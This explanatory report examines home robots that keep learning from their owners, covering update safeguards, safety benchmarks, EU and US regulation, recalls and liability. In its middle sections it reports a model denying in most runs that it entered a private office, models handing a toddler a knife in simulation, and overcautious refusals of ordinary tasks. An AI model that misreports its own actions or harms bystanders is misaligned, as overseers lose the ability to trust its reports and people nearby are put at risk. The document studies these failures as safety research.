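The tests that need the least computation run first, so an update that changes too much never reaches the simulator. For the drinks robot, a trust region might allow the preferred speed to rise by at most 0.05 meters a second per update. That would block a sudden jump after one bad evening, but 30 daily updates of that size would still add 1.5 meters a second, so the robot also needs a limit on how far it can depart in total from the factory version. Nguyen and colleagues suggest shrinking the permitted step when the robot is uncertain. After someone replaces its gripper, for example, it would make only small corrections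 to its grasp until it had more experience with the new one.

The verification gate is the best way to handle rare hazards. In the earlier example, a child crossed the robot's path on 1 trip in 1,000, so a home with five trips a day would need more than 1,600 years to produce 3,000 crossings. A simulator can stage that many quickly. If the updated robot stops correctly in all 3,000, its failure rate in such crossings is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the simulated robot and a simulated child who moves as the programmers imagined.

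As a robot wears, the simulator used to test its updates can become inaccurate. Suppose the simulator assumes braking at 1.67 meters per second squared, but worn tires have cut that by a third. From 1 meter per second, the simulated robot stops in 30 centimeters and the real one in 45. The robot could pass every simulated test of an update with 10 centimeters to spare and still hit someone. A robot can check for this by comparing its predicted and actual stopping distances on ordinary trips, and refuse updates when they differ. That would catch gradual wear in the brakes, but not a part that fails without warning.

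Monotonicity, the layer that Nguyen and colleagues found missing from humanoid systems, would have rejected the earlier update that made ordinary trips more successful but halved the robot's correct stops for a child. It is hard to apply because test scores vary by chance. With 200 test crossings, a robot that truly stops 99% of the time will often score 98% or 100%. If engineers dismiss each drop of one percentage point as noise, 20 updates could take the robot from 99% to 79% without failing any check. Comparing each update with the factory version as well as the previous one would prevent this decline, but some harmless improvements would fail by chance.

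The alignment check protects bystanders least, because an update that makes the tea arrive faster matches the owner's intent exactly, even if it endangers bystanders. The check is more useful when a robot writes its own goals, which, as Nguyen and colleagues note, no human may have examined.

Their human envelope is the only layer still available once the robot has adopted an update. As a model for automating that layer, they point to ShieldAgent, a program that turns written policies into rules and checks another software agent's actions against them. ShieldAgent found 90.1% of violations, which is impressive for software, but it would still miss about one in ten.

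To measure how well such checks work over a robot's life, Nguyen and colleagues propose a *safety-regression rate*:

σ = number of update steps that leave the robot outside its safe region / total number of update steps

A robot that made 50 updates in a year and broke a protected constraint after two of them would score 4%. This score is more informative than a single factory test, but it counts a slightly late stop the same as a complete failure to stop, and someone still has to decide which skills to protect. The measure is also still a proposal, since the field has no benchmark designed for humanoids that keep learning.

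### Rules about meaning

A robot can set a hot pan on the floor next to a toddler without exceeding any limit on speed or force. To avoid this, it has to know that hot pans burn and that toddlers grab things. *Semantic safety* is the term for commonsense rules that prevent such harm, and Google DeepMind tests it with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV.

The first approach was to write the rules down. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes "constitutions", ordinary-language rules for safe behavior that engineers place at the start of a model's instructions. Automatically amending one machine-written constitution raised agreement with the benchmark's answers from 68.7% to 80.6%. The rules are easy to read and revise, but the model still has to recognize when one applies.

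Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built the second version from American hospital reports of real injuries. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images that test whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot body. The best models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in over 90% of the written scenarios, but were only 74% accurate at judging whether a proposed action would make things safer. When the danger appeared in video instead of text, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. In the image test, models broke the stated constraint between 38.6% and 75% of the time.

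Smaller, faster models generally did worse, and all models did better when they had more time to reason. This tradeoff is awkward for a moving robot, which often has to respond within a fraction of a second.

Scores have risen sharply since. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's steps and leaves the movements to another model. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives the company's figures for it, its predecessor and two general-purpose models:

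| Test | ER 1.6 | ER 2 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Human proximity, at 1 meter | 51.1% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 83.4% |

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. But when asked to find the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. At 50 milliliters a second, stopping that late would put 48 milliliters too much in the cup.

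The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to what a home robot needs. It tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The company reports the results in a separate safety report, so the July table does not cover these abilities. The company followed with another model in November, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety, so July's scores may already understate the state of the art.

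Even 93% is far too low for the robot's only means of noticing people. Utomo also reports that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one camera image a second, and in that time a robot moving at 0.5 meters a second covers the entire minimum distance in the filter example. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The terms in its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), rule out uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which arguably includes carrying hot tea past a child. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the company's design, which puts semantic reasoning on top of separate physical safety systems such as collision avoidance.

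High scores on written questions can also mislead readers about how safely a model will control a robot. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but were much less safe when they controlled a simulated robot in it, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen at home. The result is still strong evidence that a model can follow a rule in writing and break it when controlling a robot because it misunderstands its surroundings.

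Better motor skills may make such mistakes more dangerous, since a robot that would once have dropped the knife may now deliver it. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points across four handling tasks. Some current models are also not steady enough to test near people. *LEASH* (2026), which evaluates an added safety layer for robot planners, excluded GPT-6 Luna from its experiments on a real arm because the model had moved the arm unpredictably. Refusal is also a weak safeguard. In *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026), Popular AI counted 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials of deliberately dangerous orders on real arms.

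Semantic rules are still worth having because the lower control layers can't recognize a hot pan. But the rules also cause unnecessary refusals. A robot that won't put any hot dish on a table because a child lives in the house will soon annoy its owner, who may then teach it to be less careful.

### Asking, recording and resetting

The robot can ask the owner before it adopts a risky preference. After several requests for faster tea, it might tell the owner that it could cross the room at 0.6 meters a second instead of 0.5, but that it would need more space to stop and would keep the new speed until someone reversed the change. If nobody answered, it would keep its old speed. This would prevent a lasting change when the owner only wanted to hurry the robot once, such as before catching a train.

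A robot that asked for approval on each of five daily trips would ask about 1,800 questions a year, and most owners would soon agree without listening. If it asked only when the speed rose 0.1 above the last approved value, going from 0.5 to 0.8 would take three questions. The robot should not need permission to slow down or keep farther away.

Asking the owner to approve a change has two weaknesses. A robot that asks only when it is uncertain will not ask when it is confident but wrong, so some types of change should always trigger a request. The owner who approves a change is often not the person it puts at risk, so approval should never alter a safety limit.

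A visible log lets other people notice what the owner has overlooked. For each update, it could record the date, who gave the feedback, the old and new behavior, and which tests the robot passed. It should also record how the robot behaved afterward. If the robot's closest pass to a person had shrunk from 60 centimeters to 45 over 150 trips, the owner's partner could see this in the log and object before anyone was hurt. Distances and speeds are enough for this, so the robot doesn't need to keep video of the household.

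Nguyen and colleagues warn that engineers have no agreed way to audit a learned change after it is made. A partner would learn nothing useful from a log entry that reads "new weights installed", so the log should describe changes by their measured effect. The log must also be based on data from sensors and a separate program, not on the robot's own account. In 62 of 100 runs of one simulation by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

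A reset returns the robot to an earlier state if something has gone wrong. A full factory reset is simple to understand, but it could make some homes more dangerous. For example, an owner with poor balance may have taught the robot to move at 0.3 meters per second, and a factory reset would raise that to 0.5. A better reset would remove the changes that let the robot move faster, use more force or come closer to people, and keep those that made it more cautious unless someone chose to delete them.

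Resetting a robot to an earlier policy should not also restore its old model of its own body. If a robot returns in November to a policy that passed its tests in March, its brakes may have worn since then. It has to keep its current measurements of brake wear and repeat the stopping tests before it carries anything hot.

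## Rules for selling and updating a robot that keeps learning

A manufacturer must show that a robot is safe before selling it in the European Union. In the United States, a company can usually start selling a home robot without approval, but it must report serious dangers it discovers later. Learning complicates both systems, because a robot that passed its tests in March may behave differently by June.

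### What the EU requires before sale

On January 20, 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive as the EU's main law on the physical safety of robots. It requires the manufacturer to assess and reduce the risks, compile a technical file, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, a procedure called conformity assessment. For most machines the manufacturer does this alone, so a CE mark usually doesn't mean that an authority has examined the product.

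The risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale from the way it intends the machine's behavior to evolve. It must also cover every "exposed person", meaning anyone in the danger zone, which includes a child on the floor as well as the owner who asks the robot to bring tea faster.

Several of the regulation's requirements bear directly on learning:

| Requirement | What it could mean for the drinks robot |
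|---|---|
| Prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including during learning | Repeated requests can't raise the speed above a safe maximum |
| Keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space | The robot doesn't start lifting people because its owner praised it for lifting boxes |
| Make it possible to correct a self-evolving machine at all times | Someone can remove a dangerous habit after the robot has learned it |
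| Keep data on safety software's decisions for one year | An authority can find out why the robot didn't stop for a child |
| Keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload | An authority can find out which version was running |

The first requirement applies to changes made by the machine and by its "operators", a term that includes anyone who operates or adjusts it. Taken literally, it could forbid almost any increase in speed. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 meters a second would raise the force of the earlier chest collision from about 167 newtons to 200, which is more dangerous but still below the limit of 280. A more workable reading would let owners teach the robot anything within limits the manufacturer has tested. The same provision supports this reading, because it requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment.

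The second requirement works well for a machine with one job, but it constrains a humanoid much less if the manufacturer defines its task as "household chores" and its movement space as the whole home.

Manufacturers keep the records only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This provision does not give access to an owner's partner who wants to know why the robot now passes so close.

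### Machine or household appliance?

The Machinery Regulation may not apply to the drinks robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is normally radio equipment. The preamble gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example, but the regulation doesn't define "household appliance".

The old directive has a similar exclusion, and the European Commission's guide to it describes appliances as equipment for housekeeping tasks such as washing, cleaning and cooking. The guide classes vacuum cleaners as appliances and electric gardening machines as machinery. By that test, robot vacuums are excluded but robot mowers are not.

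A robot that carries tea is harder to classify. Fetching drinks resembles housekeeping, but the EU listed the 2014 standard for personal care robots among those that support the machinery directive, which suggests that it regards such robots as machinery. A humanoid that vacuums, cooks and helps someone out of a chair could fall into either category. The same model sold to hotels would not be for domestic use, so a manufacturer could face more detailed rules for a robot in a hotel lobby than for an identical one in a home with a toddler.

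If the drinks robot is an appliance, the law on radio equipment still requires it to be safe, but has no specific rule about learned behavior. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024, fills part of the gap by covering risks to consumers that more specific EU laws leave out. Anyone assessing a product's safety under it must consider, where relevant, the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" and the risks to vulnerable consumers such as children and older people. Manufacturers must analyze the risks before sale and report accidents afterward. These duties are useful but much less exact than a ban on hazardous changes during learning.

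### When an outside body has to check

Manufacturers of some machinery must involve a *notified body* in assessing their products. This is an independent organization that a national government has designated to check products. The Machinery Regulation requires this for machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. The draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, confirm that the outside check is mandatory for this category. Makers of certain other risky machines, such as chainsaws, can assess their own products if they fully apply suitable standards.

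A safety function is a function that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A learned system that detects a child and stops the robot therefore needs the outside check, but a learned policy that decides how fast to bring the tea probably doesn't, provided that something else keeps people safe. In that check, the notified body assesses the embedded learning system and not the complete machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

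This gives manufacturers another reason to put a fixed speed limiter between the learned policy and the motors. But if fixed parts perform all the safety functions, nobody outside the company may ever examine what an owner can teach the robot.

It is also unclear which systems are "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that a child detector trained in the factory and then frozen still counts, because its unpredictability comes from training and remains after learning stops. The European Union's preamble excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to describe a frozen detector. But the preamble also justifies the outside check by these systems' opacity and dependence on data, and freezing a neural network changes neither. Intertek would gain business from its interpretation, though the text gives it some support.

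The Commission's new guide could settle the question in practice, although it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission had released four chapters by November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI-supported safety functions. Manufacturers may therefore have to choose an interpretation before the Commission publishes its own.

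### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act addresses learning after sale more directly. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. The close passes that seemed harmless because the owner's mother pulled in her feet are an example of such a loop.

Article 43(4), in the Act's original 2024 text, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts learned changes that the developer determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. For instance, the maker of the drinks robot could document that feedback may set its speed from 0.3 to 0.8 meters a second. An increase from 0.5 to 0.7 would then need no new assessment, but an increase to 1.2 would fall outside the exemption.

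The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under it, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

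The Commission must carry over the substance of Article 15, so a duty to control feedback loops should eventually apply to high-risk systems in machinery. It does not have to carry over Article 43, so whether a learned change means a machine must be reassessed will depend mainly on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of substantial modification. Until the new requirements apply, which could be more than 18 months after January 2027, machinery has only that regulation's existing rules on learning.

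Most of both laws might not apply to a robot that counts as a household appliance. The AI Act's high-risk rules will still apply directly to radio equipment, also from August 2, 2028. But an AI system in such a product is high-risk only if, among other conditions, the product needs an outside assessment. Manufacturers may assess the safety of radio equipment themselves, and under the Omnibus, an outside assessment doesn't count if it covers only matters such as radio interference, so few home robots classed as appliances would probably be high-risk.

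The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component" by excluding AI that serves only convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that learns when the owner likes tea serves convenience, but if it also steers the arm that holds the tea, its failure could scald someone, and the exclusion shouldn't apply.

### When a learned change reopens the question

Under the Machinery Regulation, a *substantial modification* is a physical or digital change after sale that meets all of these conditions:

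1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. It makes new protection necessary, either a guard or protective device that requires a change to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to reassess the machine. Non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. The table shows how these rules apply to imaginary cases, assuming the robot counts as machinery.

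| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Owner's feedback raises the speed from 0.5 to 0.7 m/s, within the tested range | Not a substantial modification, because the manufacturer planned for it |
| Owner's feedback raises the speed to 1.2 m/s because the manufacturer forgot to set a maximum | The owner doesn't become the manufacturer, and the original design probably broke the rule on hazardous changes |
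| The manufacturer sends an unplanned update for carrying heavy pots, and the robot needs a new stabilizer | Substantial modification, so the manufacturer has to assess the robot again |
| A hotel installs another company's software for carrying suitcases, and the robot needs a new stabilizer | Substantial modification, and whoever carried it out takes on the manufacturer's duties |

The third condition excludes many dangerous lessons from the category of substantial modifications. If the robot learns to tidy a walking frame into the corner, the remedy is to delete the habit or forbid the robot to move the frame. Neither fix requires a guard or stabilizer, so the lesson may not qualify, even if the manufacturer did not foresee it.

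The General Product Safety Regulation defines a substantial change more broadly. A change can qualify if the original risk assessment did not foresee it and it increases the risk, even if the product needs no new guard. But the regulation exempts changes that consumers make, or have someone make for them, for their own use. An owner's evening requests for faster tea would normally be exempt.

Sparing owners these duties is sensible, since few could compile a technical file for a robot, but it means that ordinary teaching rarely triggers a second assessment. The EU's approach depends on the manufacturer predicting before sale what owners will teach. If the manufacturer predicts badly, authorities can still require it to correct, withdraw or recall the robot, but only after someone notices the problem.

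### China

China's best-known rules for humanoids are guidelines that Shanghai industry organizations published in July 2024. The organizations called on manufacturers to protect human safety and dignity, provide risk warnings and prepare for emergencies. These principles would cover the drinks robot, but they don't specify which lessons it should refuse.

Rules for companion robots have concentrated on conversation. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed measures for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. They included a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use and special protection for children and older people. Such rules could apply to a talking companion robot because of what it says, but would do little about how fast it moves. Physical dangers fall under general product law, which requires companies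 to recall defective consumer goods.

### Reporting and recalls in the United States

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for most household products, does not approve robots before sale. It relies mainly on reports that companies are required to make. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the commission immediately if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. "Immediately" means within 24 hours, although a company that isn't sure may normally investigate for up to 10 working days first.

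A company may have to report a hazard even if nobody has been hurt. If a manufacturer's data showed that its robots in a thousand homes had begun passing within 45 centimeters of people, down from 60, and the robots carried boiling drinks, the company would probably have to report this. A company that collected no such data might not discover the problem, but that would only partly excuse the company, because the commission judges it by what a reasonable company in its position would know.

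Most recalls are voluntary, meaning the company agrees to them. If a company refuses, the commission can hold a hearing and then order it to stop selling the product, warn the public, and offer a repair, a replacement or a refund. A product can be defective even if it is built exactly as designed, and the commission's rules require it to consider foreseeable misuse. A robot that learns dangerous habits from ordinary praise would fit this description of a defect well, though this is an inference from the general rules.

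State lawmakers, like the Chinese regulators, have paid more attention to conversation. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. The same month, state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill to ban toys with companion chatbots for four years. Neither measure addresses physical behavior that a robot learns from its owner, such as hurrying.

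### Tesla's rolling stops

The closest American precedent involves cars, which have their own regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In October 2020, Tesla released an update to the test version of its Full Self-Driving software that let cars roll through intersections where every driver has to stop, at up to 5.6 miles an hour (9 kilometers an hour). According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a car could do this if the driver had enabled the function in the profile settings, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough, and no road into the intersection had a speed limit above 30 miles an hour. Otherwise the car stopped completely.

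Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla disabled the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). But Tesla told owners in its recall letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had decided a safety defect existed.

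Two details matter for home robots. Tesla had to fix the behavior even though drivers had chosen it. The defect was that the software offered the choice at all, and Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had this defect, although the function worked only for drivers who had enabled it.

The precedent is limited because Tesla made the recall decision itself, so no court ruled on whether an optional behavior can be a defect. The software's fault was also easy to identify because traffic law requires a full stop, whereas no law specifies how far from a child's feet a robot should pass with a cup of tea.

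### A chosen setting and a learned habit

Tesla's engineers programmed the rolling stop, set its maximum speed and could find it in the software. If the drinks robot had a "fast" mode that made it pass too close to people, its manufacturer would be in nearly the same position, able to test that mode before sale and switch it off in every home with one update.

A learned habit may differ from home to home and may not correspond to any line of code, so the engineers may not know it exists. The owner may not know either, because they may have asked only for quicker tea, without choosing to have the robot pass 20 centimeters from a child. Such an owner has made less of a choice than a Tesla driver who enabled rolling stops.

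A manufacturer that argued it never designed the dangerous behavior would have a weak defense if the behavior was a foreseeable result of the learning system. Suppose 300 of 10,000 robots have learned to pass too close. If the company resets only those 300, any of the 10,000 can still learn the same behavior next month. As with Tesla's cars, the defect is in all of them, because they all lack a limit that would have prevented them from learning it.

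A proper remedy would add that limit to every robot and then check whether old habits still caused trouble within it. If they did, the company would have to undo them and repeat its safety tests. Tesla could tell owners that they only needed to install the update, but owners of a taught robot might also have to watch how it behaved afterward and teach it some of their harmless preferences again.

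## Who is liable when a taught robot injures someone

Suppose a family buys the drinks robot in the spring of 2027. It moves at 0.5 meters a second at first, but after months of requests for quicker tea, it moves at 1.2 and takes the direct route to the sofa. A friend visits with her three-year-old son, who sits on the floor to play. The robot brakes too late, the cup tips over and the tea scalds the boy. His treatment, scars and pain amount to 300,000 euros or dollars in damages. The manufacturer had not capped the speed the robot could learn.

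The boy's parents can claim on his behalf against the manufacturer, the owner or both. Under *product liability*, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries that a defective product causes, often even if it was careful. Under *negligence*, anyone who fails to take reasonable care, including the owner, has to pay for the resulting harm.

### The EU's new rules

The EU has had common rules on product liability since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces them for products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The original text gave the date as December 9, which the EU corrected in May 2026.

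A robot sold in November 2026 normally stays under the old rules, however much it learns later. There may be an exception if continuous learning substantially modifies the robot, because the preamble to the European Union's new rules treats such a product as newly supplied. However, few lessons are likely to qualify as substantial modifications.

A directive works through national laws, and many countries are late. In about August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Austria's government had published a draft but not sent a bill to parliament, and that Bulgaria's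 draft had not reached parliament by November 27.

If the accident happens in a country that has missed the deadline, the boy generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and he might have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Whether the robot was defective

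Under Article 7 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large can expect, so an owner's tolerance for a fast-moving robot doesn't lower the standard for a guest. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm that behavior causes.

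The boy's lawyers would therefore point to the missing cap. They could also argue that foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration and the way children behave. A warning in the manual to keep children away would not be enough because, under the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The case would be harder to decide if the robot had a well-tested cap, had already slowed down, and hit the boy because he ran out from behind the sofa. Roberta Nelson Shea, of the robot arm maker Universal Robots, told Raconteur that devices designed to detect children reliably did not yet exist. A manufacturer might argue that the public can't expect a robot to have a detector that nobody can build. The stronger argument seems to be that a robot that can't reliably detect a child shouldn't carry boiling tea in an open cup, especially when a lid is cheap.

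### Defects that arise after the sale

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. The drinks robot was set to a safe speed when it left the factory, but Article 11 removes this defense when the defect is due to software, a connected digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A company that can still send updates has that control. The preamble also mentions machine-learning algorithms in this context, so the rule isn't confined to updates that engineers write.

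The manufacturer could reply that the owner's feedback, not the software, caused the defect. This reply is weak because the feedback affected the robot only through the company's own learning program. And if, by analogy with Tesla's recall, the defect is the missing cap, it was present from the start.

The defense is stronger if the owner installs another company's program that removes the cap. The robot's manufacturer doesn't consent to such an installation merely by making it technically possible, so the boy might have to claim against the program's maker. If the robot's manufacturer had presented the program as part of its product, it would remain liable too.

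A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while the product was within the manufacturer's control. The company's own ignorance is no excuse. Because so much research has been published on how learned rewards go wrong, a manufacturer would struggle to show that nobody could have discovered the danger of uncapped speed. Countries may drop this defense, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it for most products.

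### The owner's part in the accident

The manufacturer will point out that the owner kept asking for more speed. Under Article 13, this doesn't reduce what the boy receives, because the manufacturer owes the victim the full amount even when a defect and a third party's act together cause the injury. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of the money from the owner under national law.

A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person, or anyone for whom the injured person is responsible, was at fault. A three-year-old isn't responsible for his mother, so under the article's wording her failure to watch him shouldn't reduce his compensation.

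The result could be different if the tea scalded the owner. Asking for quicker tea is ordinary use and hardly seems careless. But if the owner had ignored a manufacturer's update that capped the speed, a court could reduce the owner's compensation. The preamble gives negligent failure to install an update as an example of grounds for a reduction.

### The same accident in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have developed much of it case by case. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary by the American Law Institute. Under its test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

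A court might weigh the cost of a speed cap against the injuries it would prevent. In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 drinks robots, each robot lasts five years and makes five 8-meter trips a day. A cap of 0.8 meters a second requires a $15 part per robot, or $150,000 in total. It also adds 3.3 seconds to each trip, or about 17,000 hours of waiting a year across the fleet. At $10 an hour, five years of waiting costs about $850,000, which brings the total to roughly $1 million. If the cap prevents two scalds a year at $300,000 each, it saves $3 million over the five years. On these invented figures, leaving out the cap is unreasonable, even with waiting time valued generously.

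The boy would have an easier case in California. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), courts there can find a product's design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The boy could also claim that the manufacturer failed to warn the owner that a faster robot would need more space to stop. But a warning does not replace a safer design that the company could reasonably have adopted, and a warning to the owner would not have reached the boy.

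Misuse is a poor defense when the manufacturer could foresee it. Nelson Shea, in Raconteur, gives the example of a label on American lawnmowers that tells people not to lift them to trim hedges. A manufacturer can far more easily predict that owners will hurry a robot than that they will trim a hedge with a lawnmower.

A manufacturer might argue instead that the owner altered the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court rejected a design claim against the maker of a molding machine because the injured worker's employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift designed with a removable overhead guard. A robot designed for owners to teach resembles the forklift more than the molding machine.

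Some duties continue after the sale. Under the *Restatement*, a seller must warn people about a danger if a reasonable seller would, which depends partly on whether it can identify and reach them. A company whose robots are online and linked to customer accounts can do this much more easily than a ladder maker can. The duty to recall is much narrower and usually arises only when the government orders a recall or the company starts one and handles it carelessly.

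The boy doesn't need to have bought or used the robot to bring a claim. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court allowed bystanders to sue over injuries from a defective car, reasoning that they deserve more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product or choose a different one. The same reasoning fits a visiting toddler.

### Dividing the bill

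American law may leave the boy worse off in how it divides the damages. Suppose a court assigns 60% of the fault to the manufacturer and 40% to the owner, who has no insurance and can pay only 20,000.

| Rule | Boy receives from manufacturer | Boy receives from owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | €300,000 | Nothing further | €300,000 |
| US state where each party owes the whole amount | $300,000 | Nothing further | $300,000 |
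| US state where each party owes only its share | $180,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |

In the first two rows, the manufacturer may try to recover the owner's 40%, and it bears the loss if the owner can't pay. In the last row, the boy bears that loss if the owner can't pay.

A Miami jury divided fault in a similar way in August 2025. A Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged had killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for his phone. The jury assigned him two-thirds of the fault and Tesla one-third, which made Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Autopilot had not learned its behavior from this driver, so the case doesn't settle how a jury would treat a taught habit,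 but it suggests that a manufacturer can be liable to bystanders even when the user is mostly at fault.

An injured owner's fault normally reduces the award. When Stella Liebeck sued McDonald's over coffee she had spilled on herself, a jury in 1994 found her 20% at fault, which cut her compensation from $200,000 to $160,000, before punitive damages.

### When teaching a robot is careless

To win a negligence claim against the owner, the boy has to show that a reasonable person would have acted differently. If the app gave no sign of danger, asking the robot to bring tea faster probably wasn't careless. The boy's claim is much stronger if the robot had brushed past another child the week before, or if the owner had dismissed an alert about its stopping distance and still let it carry tea around a toddler.

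Better information can therefore shift blame from the company to the customer. A manufacturer might ask the owner to approve every increase in speed partly to collect evidence for a future lawsuit. Courts should be cautious about these approvals, since an owner who taps "yes" for a faster robot may not realize how close it will come to people's feet.

In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament proposed that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. The resolution, which wasn't binding, also distinguished skills that people teach a robot from those it acquires by itself. The drinks robot shows why the proposal is difficult to apply. Its owner taught it to hurry, but it learned by itself to save time by passing close to people. Training time is also a poor measure of responsibility, because an owner who has given 3,000 star ratings may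 understand their effect less well than an engineer who changed one line of code.

Some countries don't require proof of carelessness. In France, a person is liable for damage done by a thing in their custody, which courts define as use, direction and control. French courts have sometimes separated custody of a thing's behavior from custody of its internal structure, in cases dating back to exploding oxygen cylinders in the 1950s. An owner clearly uses and directs a drinks robot, but a learned habit is both behavior and, in a sense, internal structure. The new directive still allows national claims like this as long as they don't rest on the product being defective.

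### Robots and dogs

Like a taught robot, an animal learns from its owner and can surprise them. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu (2009), in *Robots as Animals*, proposed using the law on domestic animals as a model for robots. Under the traditional common-law rule, a domestic animal's owner who was not careless is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that this particular animal was dangerous. People call this the "one-bite rule", though a growl or a lunge can be enough warning. Many American states have since made dog owners liable for the first bite too. German law holds the keeper of a pet liable without fault, but the keeper of a working animal can avoid liability by proving they took proper care.

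The traditional rule would make the drinks robot's owner liable once they had reason to know of its habit, for example after it had spilled tea in front of someone's feet. Strict rules for dogs, applied to the robot, would make the owner liable even for the first scald. The argument for strictness is that the owner benefits from the robot, decides when to use it around guests and can shut it in the kitchen.

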